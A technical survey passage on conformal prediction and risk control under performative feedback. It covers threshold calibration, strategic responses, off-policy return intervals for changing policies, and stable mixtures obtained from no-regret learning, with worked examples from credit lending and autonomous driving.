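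L_CP can still be finite over the particular distributions that a controller causes, but it may exceed 1. When normally distributed errors all grow by the same factor, as in the pedestrian example, the 90% quantile moves by 2.06 times the Wasserstein-1 distance. With T(q) = 1 + 1.5q, L_MPC is 0.73. Someone who assumed L_CP was at most 1 would expect the thresholds to converge, but they go from 1 to 2.5 to 4.75 and keep growing.

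One fix is to measure shifts by the largest distance any score has to move. L_CP is then at most 1, but L_MPC may become infinite. For example, a vehicle that must stay outside a circle around another vehicle can pass on either side, and a tiny change in the circle's radius can make it switch sides. Binny and Dixit's justification for a finite L_MPC excludes such abrupt switches.

### Approaching the threshold from the safe side

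When the pedestrians' 90% quantile jumped by 2.5 metres, the miss rate at a threshold of 0.5 metres rose only from 9.5% to 10.5%. *Performative Risk Control* works with the miss rate. Its loss lies between 0 and 1 and never rises as the threshold λ increases, so higher values of λ are safer. At a known value, λ_safe, the loss is zero. For a bank, λ_safe could mean sending every application to a human reviewer.

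Let R(λ,λ′) be the expected loss of threshold λ′ on the data that results from deploying λ. The goal is to keep R(λ,λ) at or below a limit α. The sensitivity condition requires that, for any fixed λ′, changing the deployed threshold from λ₁ to λ₂ moves the distribution of losses by at most κ|λ₁ − λ₂| in Wasserstein-1 distance. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this distance is the absolute change in the miss rate.

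The procedure starts at λ_safe. In each round it collects n cases under the current threshold λₜ₋₁ and moves to the lowest λ for which

average loss of λ on these cases + c + τ(λₜ₋₁ − λ) ≤ α.

Here c is a margin for sampling error, and τ is a guard against the population's response, chosen to be at least κ. If no lower value qualifies, the threshold stays where it is. The safety proof adds up the two sources of error:

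1. On the old data, the new threshold has an expected loss of at most α − τ(λₜ₋₁ − λₜ), with high probability.
2. Deploying it raises that loss by at most κ(λₜ₋₁ − λₜ).
3. Since τ is at least κ, the loss on the new data is at most α.

The procedure stops when a step is smaller than (Δα − 2c)/(2τ), where Δα is the slack the user accepts. With probability at least 1 − δ, every deployed threshold has an expected loss of at most α, and the final one has an expected loss of at least α − Δα. The margin c allows for the largest possible number of rounds, so this guarantee holds for the whole sequence at once.

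This procedure does not need a contraction, unlike the search for a fixed point by repeated calibration. A stronger response only makes it slower, because no step can exceed α/τ. With a limit α of 10% and a guard τ of 0.25 per metre, the car could reduce its distance by at most 0.4 metres per round.

The procedure stops near the first threshold at which the expected loss approaches α. This may not be the lowest safe threshold, despite the lower bound on the final loss. The population changes as λ decreases, so the expected loss can rise and then fall again, making a lower threshold safe too.

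*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* distinguishes this kind of risk control from coverage, because controlling an arbitrary loss doesn't guarantee how often the set contains the outcome. But if the loss is 1 for every miss and 0 otherwise, keeping the average loss to at most 10% gives at least 90% coverage. The theorem requires the loss to be continuous in λ, so an operator can replace the 0-or-1 loss with a steep ramp that never falls below it.

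### The credit-default experiment

*Performative Risk Control* tests the method on a public credit dataset. A logistic regression estimates each applicant's probability of serious delinquency, and the bank automatically accepts those with an estimate of at most 1 − λ. In the simulation, applicants lower their estimate by 0.3 if this gets them under the cutoff, without changing whether they will default. The loss is 1 when the bank automatically accepts someone who defaults. (The paper's printed formula has the decision reversed, which would make the loss rise with λ, but its description and results match this version.)

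Moving the cutoff changes the behaviour only of applicants near the edge of the group who can reach it. The sensitivity κ is therefore at most the share of defaulters, 0.432, times the highest density of their estimates, 3.20, which gives 1.38. The peak density comes from a 20-bin histogram, which could miss a narrower, higher peak.

The paper reports 1,000 trials for each of several values of τ, with 2,000 cases per round, α = 0.3, Δα = 0.082 and δ = 0.1. At τ = 2, which satisfies the theorem, almost every trial ended with a loss between 0.218 and 0.3. Values of τ from 0.5 to 1 also kept the final loss under 0.3, although they are below the theorem's threshold of 1.38. Much smaller values let the loss exceed 0.3. The theorem allows for several hundred rounds at τ = 2, but the trials ended within about 16.

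A limit of 0.3 is loose for these data. Defaulters make up 43.2% of the applicants, so the bank could automatically accept 69% of the defaulters and still meet the limit. The simulation also reveals every applicant's outcome, whereas a real bank has no outcomes for the applicants it turned down, so it can't estimate the loss at a lower λ.

A second test controls the average of the worst 10% of losses, on data where 6.4% of borrowers default. Shifts in this tail can affect the average ten times as much, so τ must be at least 10κ, or 2.05. The paper used 10,000 cases per round and accepted a slack of 0.12 below a limit of 0.25. The final losses stayed within these bounds even though τ was 2, just under the required value.

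### Covering a range of responses

An operator who can't deploy repeatedly can prepare for many possible responses in advance. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2024) starts with a set of ways in which people might change their features, including no change. For each calibration case, it computes the score under every response in the set, keeps the worst, and ranks these worst scores as in ordinary split conformal calibration. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable before anyone responds, so are their worst scores, and the prediction set contains the outcome under every listed response at once with probability at least 1 − α.

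This method needs a single calibration on old data and does not require a fixed point or a bound on sensitivity. However, the operator must know the possible responses and assume that they do not change the outcomes. The method therefore does not cover pedestrians who walk differently or borrowers who default because of a higher rate.

The proof also requires that the listed responses not depend on the threshold. If people do react to it, Csillag and colleagues suggest listing their response to every possible threshold. This can make the chosen threshold larger than necessary. In the pedestrian example, where T(q) = 1 + q/2, preparing for all thresholds up to 10 gives q = 6, three times the fixed point of 2. But since 6 is within that range, the operator can then prepare only for thresholds up to 6, which gives 4, then 3, and so on down to 2. An operator who knows the whole response can therefore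 reach the fixed point without deploying anything.

Taking the worst score for each person also widens the interval. Suppose one response would cause large errors for 8% of people, and another would cause them for a different 8%. Under either response, a narrow interval covers 92%. But 16% of people have a large worst-case error, so a 90% target forces the interval to cover large errors. If only one response will occur and it does not depend on the calibration sample, the operator can calibrate for each response separately and use the largest threshold, which keeps the interval narrow in this example.

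Csillag and colleagues compared their method with standard calibration on data from before anyone responded to the model. The table shows three of their nine datasets. The people responding are simulated, and they weigh the benefit of fooling the model against the cost of changing their features. The retrained models went through ten rounds of repeated risk minimization.

| Task | Model | Coverage, standard | Coverage, strategic | Labels added per set |
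|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit default | Ordinary | 77% | 90% | 0.46 |
| Credit default | Retrained | 75% | 90% | 0.39 |
| Student dropout | Ordinary | 57% | 90% | 1.08 |
| Student dropout | Retrained | 76% | 91% | 0.52 |
| Spam | Ordinary | 15% | 91% | 1.06 |
| Spam | Retrained | 40% | 90% | 0.38 |

An extra label in a prediction set matters more when there are only two possible labels, as in credit default, because a set containing both rules nothing out. Retraining roughly halved the number of extra labels for student dropout and cut it by almost two thirds for spam, because the retrained models were harder to manipulate. It helped much less for credit default.

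A set counts as a success in the coverage figures only if it contains the outcome under every simulated response, so standard calibration would do better against any single response. The experiments also didn't include standard calibration on data collected after people had responded, which is the natural alternative for an operator who can deploy first.

If the real response is not on the list, coverage falls by at most the average total variation distance between the real response and the closest listed one. This bound is useless for responses without randomness, because even a tiny error in the assumed response can make the distance 1. Csillag and colleagues therefore recommend modelling responses as partly random. In their simulations, coverage held when people put in less effort than expected, but generally fell below the target when they put in more, unless the list already included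 responses so strong that further effort changed little.

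## Return intervals while the policy is still changing

A bank that retrains its credit-limit policy every few months may replace the policy long before the loans made under it end. It then has complete episodes from an old policy π and needs a return interval for the next policy, π′. Calibrating on complete episodes from π′ would give that interval, but none have finished yet.

### What the old interval guarantees

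Episodes change under the new policy because it chooses different actions and because borrowers react to it, which changes the environment from M(π) to M(π′). Let c_π be the largest total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities over all states. Let c_M be the largest total variation distance between the two environments' joint distributions of the reward and next state over all states and actions.

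For episodes of H steps, the old interval loses at most H(c_π + c_M) of its coverage. To see why, imagine running an episode of each kind side by side:

1. Both start in the same state.
2. While they share a state, we can pair their random draws so that they take different actions with probability at most c_π.
3. If they take the same action, we can pair the draws so that the reward or next state differs with probability at most c_M.
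4. Adding up these chances over H steps, the two episodes differ anywhere with probability at most H(c_π + c_M).
5. Identical episodes have identical returns, so either both returns fall in the interval or neither does.

If the new policy also attracts different applicants, the change in starting states adds to the loss once, not at every step.

Suppose c_π is 0.002 and c_M is 0.001. Over 20 steps, coverage falls by at most 6 percentage points, so an interval with 90% coverage under π has at least 84% under π′. Over 200 steps, the bound on the loss is 60 points. Multiplying the chances of agreement instead of adding the chances of disagreement lowers the bound to 45 points, which guarantees only 45% coverage. The bank can restore a 90% guarantee for 20-step episodes by calibrating at 96% on the old data. From 34 steps on, H(c_π + c_M) exceeds the allowed miss rate of 10%, so this method gives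 no finite interval.

The loss grows faster if the bank keeps updating during the episode. If it makes an update of this size every month of a 20-month loan, month t can differ from the old episodes by 0.003t. The total is 0.003 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 0.63, or 63 percentage points instead of 6.

The bank can reduce the action part of the bound by averaging the change in action probabilities over the states in its old episodes, instead of using the largest change in any state. It can't do the same for the environment part, because the old records contain no reactions to π′.

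For some updates the bound is useless even when little has changed. If both policies are deterministic and choose different actions in a state that every episode visits, c_π is 1. If every reward rises by one cent, c_M is also 1, even though a 20-step return rises by only 20 cents and moving the interval up by 20 cents would restore coverage.

The bound can also be loose when many small changes partly cancel. Suppose each of 200 steps gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.500 under the old policy and 0.501 under the new one. The bound allows a loss of 20 percentage points, but the distance between the two episode distributions is only about 1.1 points. By contrast, the bound is nearly exact when the new policy causes a kind of fraud that never happened before. If that fraud has probability 0.001 per step, 18% of 200-step episodes include it.

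When discounted episodes never end, the bank can apply the bound to the early steps and also widen the interval to cover the rest. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, everything after step 44 adds less than 0.1 to the return, so the bank can apply the bound to the first 44 steps and widen the interval by 0.1 at each end.

### Reweighting old episodes

Off-policy methods evaluate one policy using data collected under another. They can remove the action part of the loss because the operator knows or can estimate how likely each policy was to take each recorded action.

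*Conformal Off-policy Prediction* (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) selects old episodes that look like episodes of the new policy. At each step of an old episode, the method draws an artificial action with probability proportional to π′/π, and it keeps the episode only if every artificial action matches the real one. The earlier bank offered 8% interest a fifth of the time and 12% otherwise, and now plans to offer 8% three fifths of the time. The ratio is 3 for 8% and ½ for 12%, so the artificial action is 8% with probability 6/7. The method keeps two sevenths of the loans, and 60% of those are at 8%, which matches the new policy. If the method drew the artificial action from the new policy itself, only 27% of the kept loans would be at 8%.

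The kept episodes may over-represent some starting states, so the method also weights each episode by the inverse of its starting state's chance of selection. The interval has at least the target coverage for any sample size if the operator knows the old policy's probabilities, but only in large samples if the operator has to estimate them.

The share of episodes that the method keeps falls quickly as episodes get longer. If the bank faced the same choice at five steps, it would keep about 4 of 2,000 episodes, fewer than the nine that a 90% interval needs. Zhang and colleagues therefore also developed versions that weight every episode instead of discarding most, or that repeat the selection many times and combine the intervals. In simulations with up to five decisions, their intervals generally reached the 90% target. Methods designed for the mean return fell well short of it in the one-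 and two-decision tests.

They also used data from an experiment on a short-video platform with two million daily users, where a pop-up window encouraged some users to try the search function. Coverage of users' search frequency was between 89.6% and 91.0%. The held-out users came from the same experiment, so this test could not show whether people would react differently once the company adopted a new pop-up policy.

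Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023), in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, keep all the episodes and rank their scores with weights. The weight for starting state x and return y is

w(x,y) = the average of ∏ₜ π′(aₜ|sₜ)/π(aₜ|sₜ) over old-policy episodes with that start and return.

The averaging is necessary because the new episode has no actions to weight yet when the method tests whether a candidate return y belongs in the interval. Errors in the weights lower coverage by at most half their average absolute value.

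The test problem was a shop that stores up to ten items and decides each day how many to order. The old policy ordered a random quantity 40% of the time and the best quantity otherwise, while the new policies randomized between 15% and 65% of the time. With 20-step episodes, a standard score kept coverage at 90%, but its intervals were centred on the old policy's returns and so had to be wide. Calibrating the two ends of the interval separately gave shorter intervals. A bootstrap method without a coverage guarantee did well only when the policies were similar, and it deteriorated faster with 40-step episodes.

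Long episodes are difficult because the ratios multiply. For a new policy that randomizes 15% of the time, 1,000 old episodes of 20 steps carry about as much information as 18 episodes from the new policy. With 40 steps, they carry less than one episode's worth. (These figures are for the raw ratios. Averaging over episodes with the same start and return helps somewhat.)

Gan and colleagues limit this growth by using only k observed rewards and filling in the rest of an endless return from their learned model. The weights then correct for k actions and for differences in the starting state. In large samples, coverage falls short of the target by at most the sum of two terms. One is half the average error in the weights. The other is

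√(2 × peak density of the return × gᵏ × model error),

where g is the discount factor and the model error is a Wasserstein-1 distance. With a peak density of 0.2, a model error of 0.1 and g = 0.8, this second term falls from 18 percentage points at k = 1 to 11 points at k = 5. But a larger k makes the weights harder to estimate.

In two simulations with 200 or 400 episodes of 30 steps, Gan and colleagues' intervals had close to 90% coverage for every k from 1 to 5. Intervals taken directly from the learned model covered too few returns. The method also had close to 90% coverage on Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The policy changes in these tests were modest. On Mountain Car, the share of decisions made by a trained policy went from 30% to 20%, and the rest were random.

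### The factor that the weights leave out

In all the simulations above, the environment stayed the same when the policy changed, and the weights depend on this. To represent π′ in the environment that it causes, each old episode would need the weight

∏ₜ π′(aₜ|sₜ)/π(aₜ|sₜ) × ∏ₜ P_π′(rₜ,sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)/P_π(rₜ,sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ),

where P_π gives the probabilities of the reward and next state in M(π). The second product is 1 in a fixed environment but generally not under performative feedback, and the old episodes can't reveal it because they all come from M(π).

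Mandal and colleagues define the probability of a path when any policy runs in the environment created by the same policy or another one. Weighting by actions alone gives an interval for the new policy π′ in M(π), the environment created by the old policy π. If borrowers react to the change in policy, π′ never runs in that environment.

Suppose borrowers on a payment holiday resume paying the next month with probability 0.50 under the old policy and 0.45 under the new one. An old episode with five resumptions should count 0.9⁵ = 0.59 times the weight given by its action ratios, and one with five failures to resume should count 1.1⁵ = 1.61 times that weight. Without this correction, the sample contains too many good episodes, and the lower end of the return interval is too high.

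Action weights are still useful because they reduce the possible loss from H(c_π + c_M) to H·c_M. In the earlier example, the possible loss falls from 6 points to 2 over 20 steps, and from 60 to 20 over 200 steps. Any error in the weights adds to the remaining loss.

### Feedback covariate shift

Sometimes the missing factor is 1 even though the model influences which cases arise. In *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022) consider an engineer who trains a model on measured proteins and uses it to propose a new one. The model determines which protein the engineer tests, but a protein's brightness doesn't depend on how it was chosen. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of the features X depends on the training data while the distribution of Y given X stays fixed.

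The engineer chose the procedure that generates proposals, and often the distribution of the original proteins, so they can compute the ratio of the two probabilities. But ordinary weights are not quite right, because the proposal depends on the same data that calibrate the interval. For each training protein, Fannjiang and colleagues compute how likely the procedure would have been to propose it if it had swapped places with the new protein. Using these probabilities in the weights gives at least the target coverage for any sample size, provided the procedure never proposes proteins that have zero probability under the original distribution.

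This takes a lot of computation, because each combination of a swap and a candidate value of Y requires a new model. With 96 training proteins and a grid of 111 brightness values, that is 97 × 111 = 10,767 models. For ridge regression, a form of linear regression, a shortcut reduces this to 97. Alternatively, the engineer can train the model on one part of the data and calibrate on the rest, which makes ordinary weights valid again.

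Fannjiang and colleagues used a dataset with measurements for all 8,192 combinations of 13 variable sites, so they could check any protein the procedure proposed. A tuning parameter controlled how strongly the procedure favoured proteins with high predicted brightness. They recommend using the intervals to choose such settings, because a more aggressive search gives higher predictions but tends to move away from the training data, into regions where the intervals are wider.

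*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) extends the idea to repeated rounds in which all earlier data influence each new choice. It still assumes that the distribution of Y given X never changes. A bank could meet this condition if X included each loan's terms and the policy affected repayment only through those terms.

### Widening the interval across updates

Pedestrians do react to a new driving policy, but they can move only so far. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues use this in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*. Their car plans a route that stays clear of a tube of radius r around the pedestrian's predicted path. Each round has four steps:

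1. Drive the current plan in n episodes, and record the largest prediction error in each.
2. Take a high quantile q of these errors.
3. Bound how far the pedestrian's path could move under the next plan. If the car's controls change by at most u at any time, this is βu for some constant β.
4. Find a new plan that is safe with radius q + βu.

The procedure needs a first radius that is known to be safe. The quantile in step 2 is higher than the target to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 episodes and a 90% target, step 2 uses the 93.9% quantile, and the next tube has at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence. That confidence applies to each update separately. For 95% confidence that the guarantee holds for all of 20 updates, the quantile would have to be about 95.5%.

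Step 4 is circular because the plan depends on the radius and the radius depends on how much the plan changes. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues either search for the smallest radius that works or assume that the controls change by at most a fixed amount per metre of radius. Multiplying that amount by β gives κ, the most that pedestrians can move per metre of change in the radius. If the measured quantile q is below the current radius r, the next radius is

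(q + κr)/(1 + κ).

If q is above r, it is (q − κr)/(1 − κ), which requires κ < 1.

Every round is safe even if the radius never settles. If κ < 1/3, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues prove that the radius converges to a fixed point, where it equals the quantile that results from using it. It may converge for a larger κ, though their proof doesn't guarantee it. When the radius shrinks, a round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is below 1 for any κ < 1. When the radius grows, the bound is 2κ/(1 − κ), which is below 1 only if κ < 1/3. Sampling errors keep the radius from settling exactly.

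In the car simulation, predictions were based on the assumption that the pedestrian would walk straight ahead, but the simulated pedestrian moved away from the car. The method started from a large radius and settled at about 0.78, with coverage at or above 90% throughout. Coverage fell almost to zero in early rounds when the radius was recalibrated each round without the extra margin, and also when it was fixed at about 0.54.

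These failures were severe because the pedestrian moved predictably. Random motion added a standard deviation of only about 0.11 in each direction by the end of an episode, so a modest shift could take nearly every path out of the tube. The episode bound would guarantee almost nothing here, since the distributions of old and new paths barely overlap. Widening the tube works because the added width depends on how far the paths move. The same method extends to returns. If no reward can change by more than e, widening the return interval by H × e at each end is enough.

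β is hard to find. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a formula that adds up the possible effects of a change over the whole episode, and small effects can compound. For the simulated pedestrian, the formula gives a β of about 190, even assuming a distance of at least 0.8 from the car. This would mean that a change of 1 in the car's speed could move the pedestrian by up to 190, but the simulated reaction can't shift the path by more than 10 in an episode. They also allow β to be estimated from data, but the guarantee then holds only if the estimate is large enough.

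The second simulation had one quadcopter flying among five others, with κ set to 0.6. This is too large for the convergence guarantee, although with shrinking steps the guarantee requires only κ < 1. The radius still fell from 8 metres to 3.8 after one round and to about 1 after five. The reward for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.7.

Every method, including those without the extra margin, avoided all collisions in this test because the other quadcopters had learned to keep away. So the test shows that the method can reduce excess caution, but not that the margin was needed. The radius was the largest of five separately calibrated quantiles, which guarantees 90% coverage for each neighbour but only 50% for all five at once. Calibrating a single quantile on the largest of the five errors in each episode would give a joint guarantee.

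### What to do at an update

The table compares the options for 20-step episodes with c_π = 0.002 and c_M = 0.001. Half-widths are in standard deviations of the return, assuming bell-shaped returns, large samples and accurate weights.

| Choice | Guaranteed coverage | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old interval | 84% | 1.65 |
| Reweight the old episodes | 88% | About 1.65 |
| Calibrate at 96% on the old episodes | 90% | 2.05 |
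| Reweight and calibrate at 92% | 90% | About 1.75 |
| Make half the update and keep the interval | 87% | 1.65 |
| Calibrate on fresh episodes | 90% | About 1.65 |

Keeping the old interval makes sense when updates are small and episodes are short, or when a few points of coverage matter less than a stable interval. The operator should report the lower guarantee. The operator should also measure each new policy's distance from the one that produced the calibration data, because measuring only from the previous policy would hide the accumulated change.

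Widening the intervals suits an operator who must meet the target from the first day. Reweighting first cuts the extra width here from 25% to 6%, but it requires recorded action probabilities and enough old episodes with the actions the new policy favours. If people's reactions shift outcomes by a limited distance, adding a fixed margin can work where the total variation bound fails.

A smaller update is attractive when mistakes are harmful and the operator can improve the policy gradually. Halving the change in action probabilities halves c_π, but it halves c_M only if the environment responds in proportion. The operator can limit the update with the cap on action ratios from Prinster and colleagues. The system enforces this cap by drawing actions from the new policy and rejecting some of them, so the same pair of policies can serve several risk tolerances without retraining. In Prinster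 and colleagues' experiments on optimizing biological sequences, moderate risk limits sometimes improved the results by avoiding wasted tests of infeasible designs. Since their guarantee assumes a fixed environment, a bank in this example should set the tolerance at 8% to keep the miss rate below 10%.

Fresh episodes are the best choice when they arrive quickly, because they require no bound on how much anyone reacts. For 20-month loans, the first complete returns arrive 20 months after the update, and the bank needs a widened interval until then. It can check its assumptions sooner by watching single steps. With 10,000 borrowers on payment holidays, a fall in the resumption rate from 50% to 45% would be obvious after a month. Confirming that the rate had changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points would take about a million borrowers.

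## When no single policy is stable

Suppose a model forecasts θ, and outcomes then have mean 1 − θ and variance 1, so a higher forecast lowers the average outcome. When θ = 0, outcomes average 1, so retraining sets θ to 1. Outcomes then average 0, and the next retraining sets θ back to 0. The model θ = ½ is stable, but ordinary retraining never reaches it.

With stale calibration, coverage falls below 90% by the same amount at every update. As in the earlier example with normal outcomes, the stale 90% interval for θ = 1 runs from −0.645 to 2.645. Deploying θ = 1 moves the mean to 0, and coverage is 73.6%. The shortfall fades when retraining converges, but here it lasts as long as the cycle. Fresh calibration gives 90% coverage with a half-width of 2.28, compared with 1.645 at the stable model.

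The operator has already deployed each model in the cycle, so it can calibrate today's interval with outcomes from two rounds ago instead of waiting for new ones, as long as the population responds the same way each time. With finite samples, the model from two rounds ago only approximately matches today's. At 10,000 outcomes per round, the two typically differ by about 0.014.

Retraining on all the outcomes so far, instead of only the latest, ends the cycle and gives the models 0, 1, ½, ½ and so on. But no retraining method can find a stable model if none exists, as with the threshold response, where the outcome is 0 if θ is at least ½ and 1 otherwise. Even when a stable model exists, it can be too hard to compute if ρ is above 1.

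### Stable mixtures

Farina and Perdomo get around both problems by letting the operator randomize. For each case, the operator draws a model θ from a fixed mixture, and the case responds to that model. The mixture has a stability gap of at most ε if

E[DPR(θ,θ)] ≤ E[DPR(θ,θ′)] + ε for every single model θ′,

where both averages are over the draw of θ. In other words, no single model would have done better by more than ε on the data that the mixture causes. As with an ordinary stable model, the comparison ignores how θ′ would itself change the data.

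The table applies this to the threshold response with squared loss. The operator uses each of two models half the time, and the best single alternative is always θ = ½, which has a loss of 0.25.

| Models in the mixture | Average loss | Stability gap | Half-width of a symmetric interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.6 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.2601 | 0.0101 | 0.51 |

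An even mix of 0 and 1 is far from stable. Each model causes the outcome it rules out, while a forecast of ½ would have been off by only ½. Models just above or below ½ do almost as well as ½, so the operator has little reason to switch to it.

The gap can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reaches it. Only θ = ½ has a loss as low as 0.25 on its own data. If an operator used it every time, every outcome would be 0, and θ = 0 would fit those outcomes perfectly.

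The near-stable mixture still gives useless symmetric intervals. With the models 0.49 and 0.51, every error is 0.51, so the intervals run from −0.02 to 1 and from 0 to 1.02, and both contain both possible outcomes. Yet the model in use determines the outcome, since 0.49 always causes a 1 and 0.51 always causes a 0. An operator who calibrated each model separately, without centring the interval on the forecast, could therefore report a single point.

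### From low regret to a stable mixture

An online learning algorithm picks a model in each round using past data, then incurs a loss on new data. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T even if an opponent picks each round's data after seeing the model, so the guarantee also covers a population that reacts to the deployed model.

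Farina and Perdomo prove that drawing uniformly from the T models of any no-regret algorithm gives a mixture whose stability gap is at most the regret divided by T. The proof goes as follows:

1. In round t the algorithm picks θₜ, and the operator deploys it and observes one case from D(θₜ).
2. Take any alternative θ′. By the regret guarantee, the deployed models' average loss on the observed cases is at most regret/T above the average loss of θ′ on those cases.
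3. Given the past, each case is a fresh draw from D(θₜ). The observed difference in loss between θₜ and θ′ is therefore the expected difference on D(θₜ) plus an error with mean zero, and these errors average out over the rounds.
4. The average of the expected differences is exactly the amount by which θ′ beats the mixture, so on average over the samples this is at most regret/T.

The argument makes no assumption about how D(θ) changes with θ, so D(θ) need not be continuous in θ or have bounded sensitivity. A high-probability version adds a term that shrinks like 1/√T.

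Ordinary retraining does not qualify. In the threshold example it loses 1 in every round, where ½ would have lost 0.25, so its regret is 0.75T. Retraining on all past data does have low regret if the loss is strongly convex. Starting from 0, it produces the models 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, 3/7 and so on, with every second model approaching ½ from below. The gap of the resulting mixture is 0.025 after 100 rounds and 0.003 after 1,000. The general bound is

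(G²/2γ)(1 + ln T)/T,

where G is the largest possible gradient of the loss. Here it gives 0.056 and 0.008.

If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, gradient descent gives a gap that shrinks like 1/√T. Without convexity, a near-stable mixture may not exist. In Farina and Perdomo's counterexample, the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which is lower when the forecast θ is farther from the outcome z, and every mixture has a gap of at least ¼. For example, if the outcome always equals the forecast, between 0 and 1, every model has the highest possible loss on its own data. For any mixture, switching to at least one of 0 and 1 would then lower the average loss by at least ¼. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover most neural networks, and neither does the basic theory of retraining.

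### Fewer deployments

Each round of a no-regret algorithm deploys a new model. In the threshold example, the general bound promises a gap of 0.001 only after about 10,000 deployments. The later method of Farina and Perdomo needs far fewer, because it works by elimination:

1. Deploy a model near the middle of the region of remaining candidates, and collect a batch of outcomes.
2. Average the gradient of the loss over the batch. If the loss is convex, every candidate on the uphill side fits these data no better than the deployed model, so discard that side.
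3. Repeat until the remaining region is so small that no candidate can beat every deployed model by more than ε, each on its own data.
4. Use the recorded gradients to calculate a weight for each deployed model.

The last step relies on the minimax theorem, which concerns games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose one player picks a mixture and a rival picks a model to beat it. If the rival moves first, the mixture player can copy its model and lose nothing. The theorem implies that, with a convex loss, the mixture player can do almost as well by moving first, so some mixture keeps the gain of every rival model as close to zero as one likes.

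In the threshold example, the method amounts to bisection. It deploys ½, ¼, ⅜, 7/16 and so on. After eight deployments, an even mix of ½ and 127/256 has a gap of 0.002, which is smaller than the gap after 1,000 rounds of retraining on all past data.

For d parameters and a stability gap of ε, the number of deployments needed grows roughly as d·log(1/ε). Farina and Perdomo also prove that when ε is below 1/d, no method can do much better in the worst case. Each deployment needs a batch of roughly 1/ε² cases, or 1/ε if the loss is strongly convex, so the method suits an operator with plenty of data per deployment.

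When ρ is at most 1, averaging the models produces a single stable model. Averaging fails for the threshold response, because the average of 0.49 and 0.51 is ½, which is not stable.

### Mixtures of policies

For reinforcement learning, Mandal considers an operator who draws a policy π from a mixture at the start of each episode and faces the environment M(π) that this policy causes. The global gap is the most that any single policy π′ could gain, on average, in the environments that the mixture causes:

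the largest value over π′ of E[V(π,π′) − V(π,π)].

Applying the regret argument directly here would require an algorithm that has low regret while the transition probabilities change from round to round. Earlier work showed that this is computationally hard in general.

Mandal therefore defines a weaker local gap. Like the global gap, it adds up the advantage of π′ over π in each state, but it weights each state by how often π visits it, not how often π′ does. The local gap therefore doesn't account for the different states that π′ may reach. For a single policy, a local gap of zero means that no small change to the policy gives a first-order improvement in the current environment.

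The local gap can always be made small, however abruptly the environment responds. In each round, the algorithm estimates the return that follows each action in each state, then raises the probability of the better actions, with larger changes in states that the policy visits often. With rewards between 0 and 1 and H = 1/(1 − g), where g is the discount factor, the local gap of the uniform mixture over T rounds is at most

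H²√(S ln A/(2T))

for S states and A actions. For ten states, two actions and H = 10, the bound guarantees a gap of 0.5 after about 139,000 rounds, when returns can be as high as 10.

Mandal's survival chain example shows why local stability can be too weak. An episode has ten stages, with two actions available at each, and gives a reward only if it survives all ten. In environment A, action 1 is safe and action 2 fails with probability 20%. In environment B, the roles are reversed. The population responds to each policy with whichever environment is worse for that policy.

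Suppose the operator mixes two policies that choose almost evenly at every stage, one leaning slightly towards action 1 and the other towards action 2. The first faces environment B and the second faces environment A. Both survive each stage about 90% of the time, and all ten stages about 35% of the time. Choosing action 1 for certain at a single stage changes nothing on average, because a policy that does so survives that stage 100% of the time in A and 80% in B. The local gap is therefore almost zero. But a policy that chose action 1 at every stage would survive all ten stages 100% of the time in A and 11% in B, for an average of 55%.

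Mandal proves that for every mixture in this chain, some single policy would raise the average survival rate by at least six percentage points. The two kinds of gap are equal when there is only one stage, so the difference between them comes from changes that help only when made together.

A small global gap is possible if transitions barely respond to the policy. Suppose that for every state and action, the transition probabilities stay within ε_P of some fixed reference, measured by the sum of absolute differences over next states. The probabilities may jump within that range, and the rewards may respond in any way. A version of the algorithm that does not weight states by visits brings the global gap down to a floor of at most gε_P·H³. With H = 10 and ε_P = 0.001, this bound is 0.9. Once ε_P exceeds about 0.011, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 10, the highest possible return.

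Mandal describes the floor as unavoidable but proves only a lower bound of gε_P·H/8, which is 800 times smaller than the floor at H = 10. This bound applies only when the number of episodes is at most K/(24ε_P²), where K is the number of actions. For 20 actions and ε_P = 0.001, that is about 830,000 episodes. Survival chains leave a gap that more data can't remove, but for the same ε_P and H, the near-even mixture described above keeps it below 0.0001, whatever the number of stages. An operator with plenty of data might therefore get much closer to global stability than the floor suggests.

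### Calibrating on a mixture

A return interval for a mixture of policies is valid even if the mixture is not stable. The operator fixes the policies and their probabilities, draws a policy independently for each episode, and calibrates on the pooled returns. The next return then comes from the same distribution as the calibration returns, so the interval contains it with probability at least 90%. The only added benefit of stability is that the operator has little reason, given the data, to replace the mixture with a single policy.

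Pooled calibration also requires weaker assumptions about how people respond. Mandal's results assume that the environment reacts to the policy drawn for the episode, so they don't apply if borrowers react to the mixture as a whole, perhaps because they know that the bank randomizes. The pooled interval is still valid in that case if the bank calibrates after borrowers have adjusted. The bank does need to collect new episodes after fixing the mixture, because during learning each policy depended on the outcomes of earlier ones.

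The 90% coverage is an average over the random choice of policy. Suppose a bank uses two policies equally often, and their returns follow bell curves with mean 100 and standard deviations of 15 and 20.4. The pooled 90% interval is 100 ± 29.4, which covers 95% of returns under the first policy and 85% under the second. The difference can be much larger when the bank uses some policies more than others. If it used one policy for a tenth of its loans, the interval could miss every return under that policy and still have 90% coverage overall, provided it covered every return under the others.

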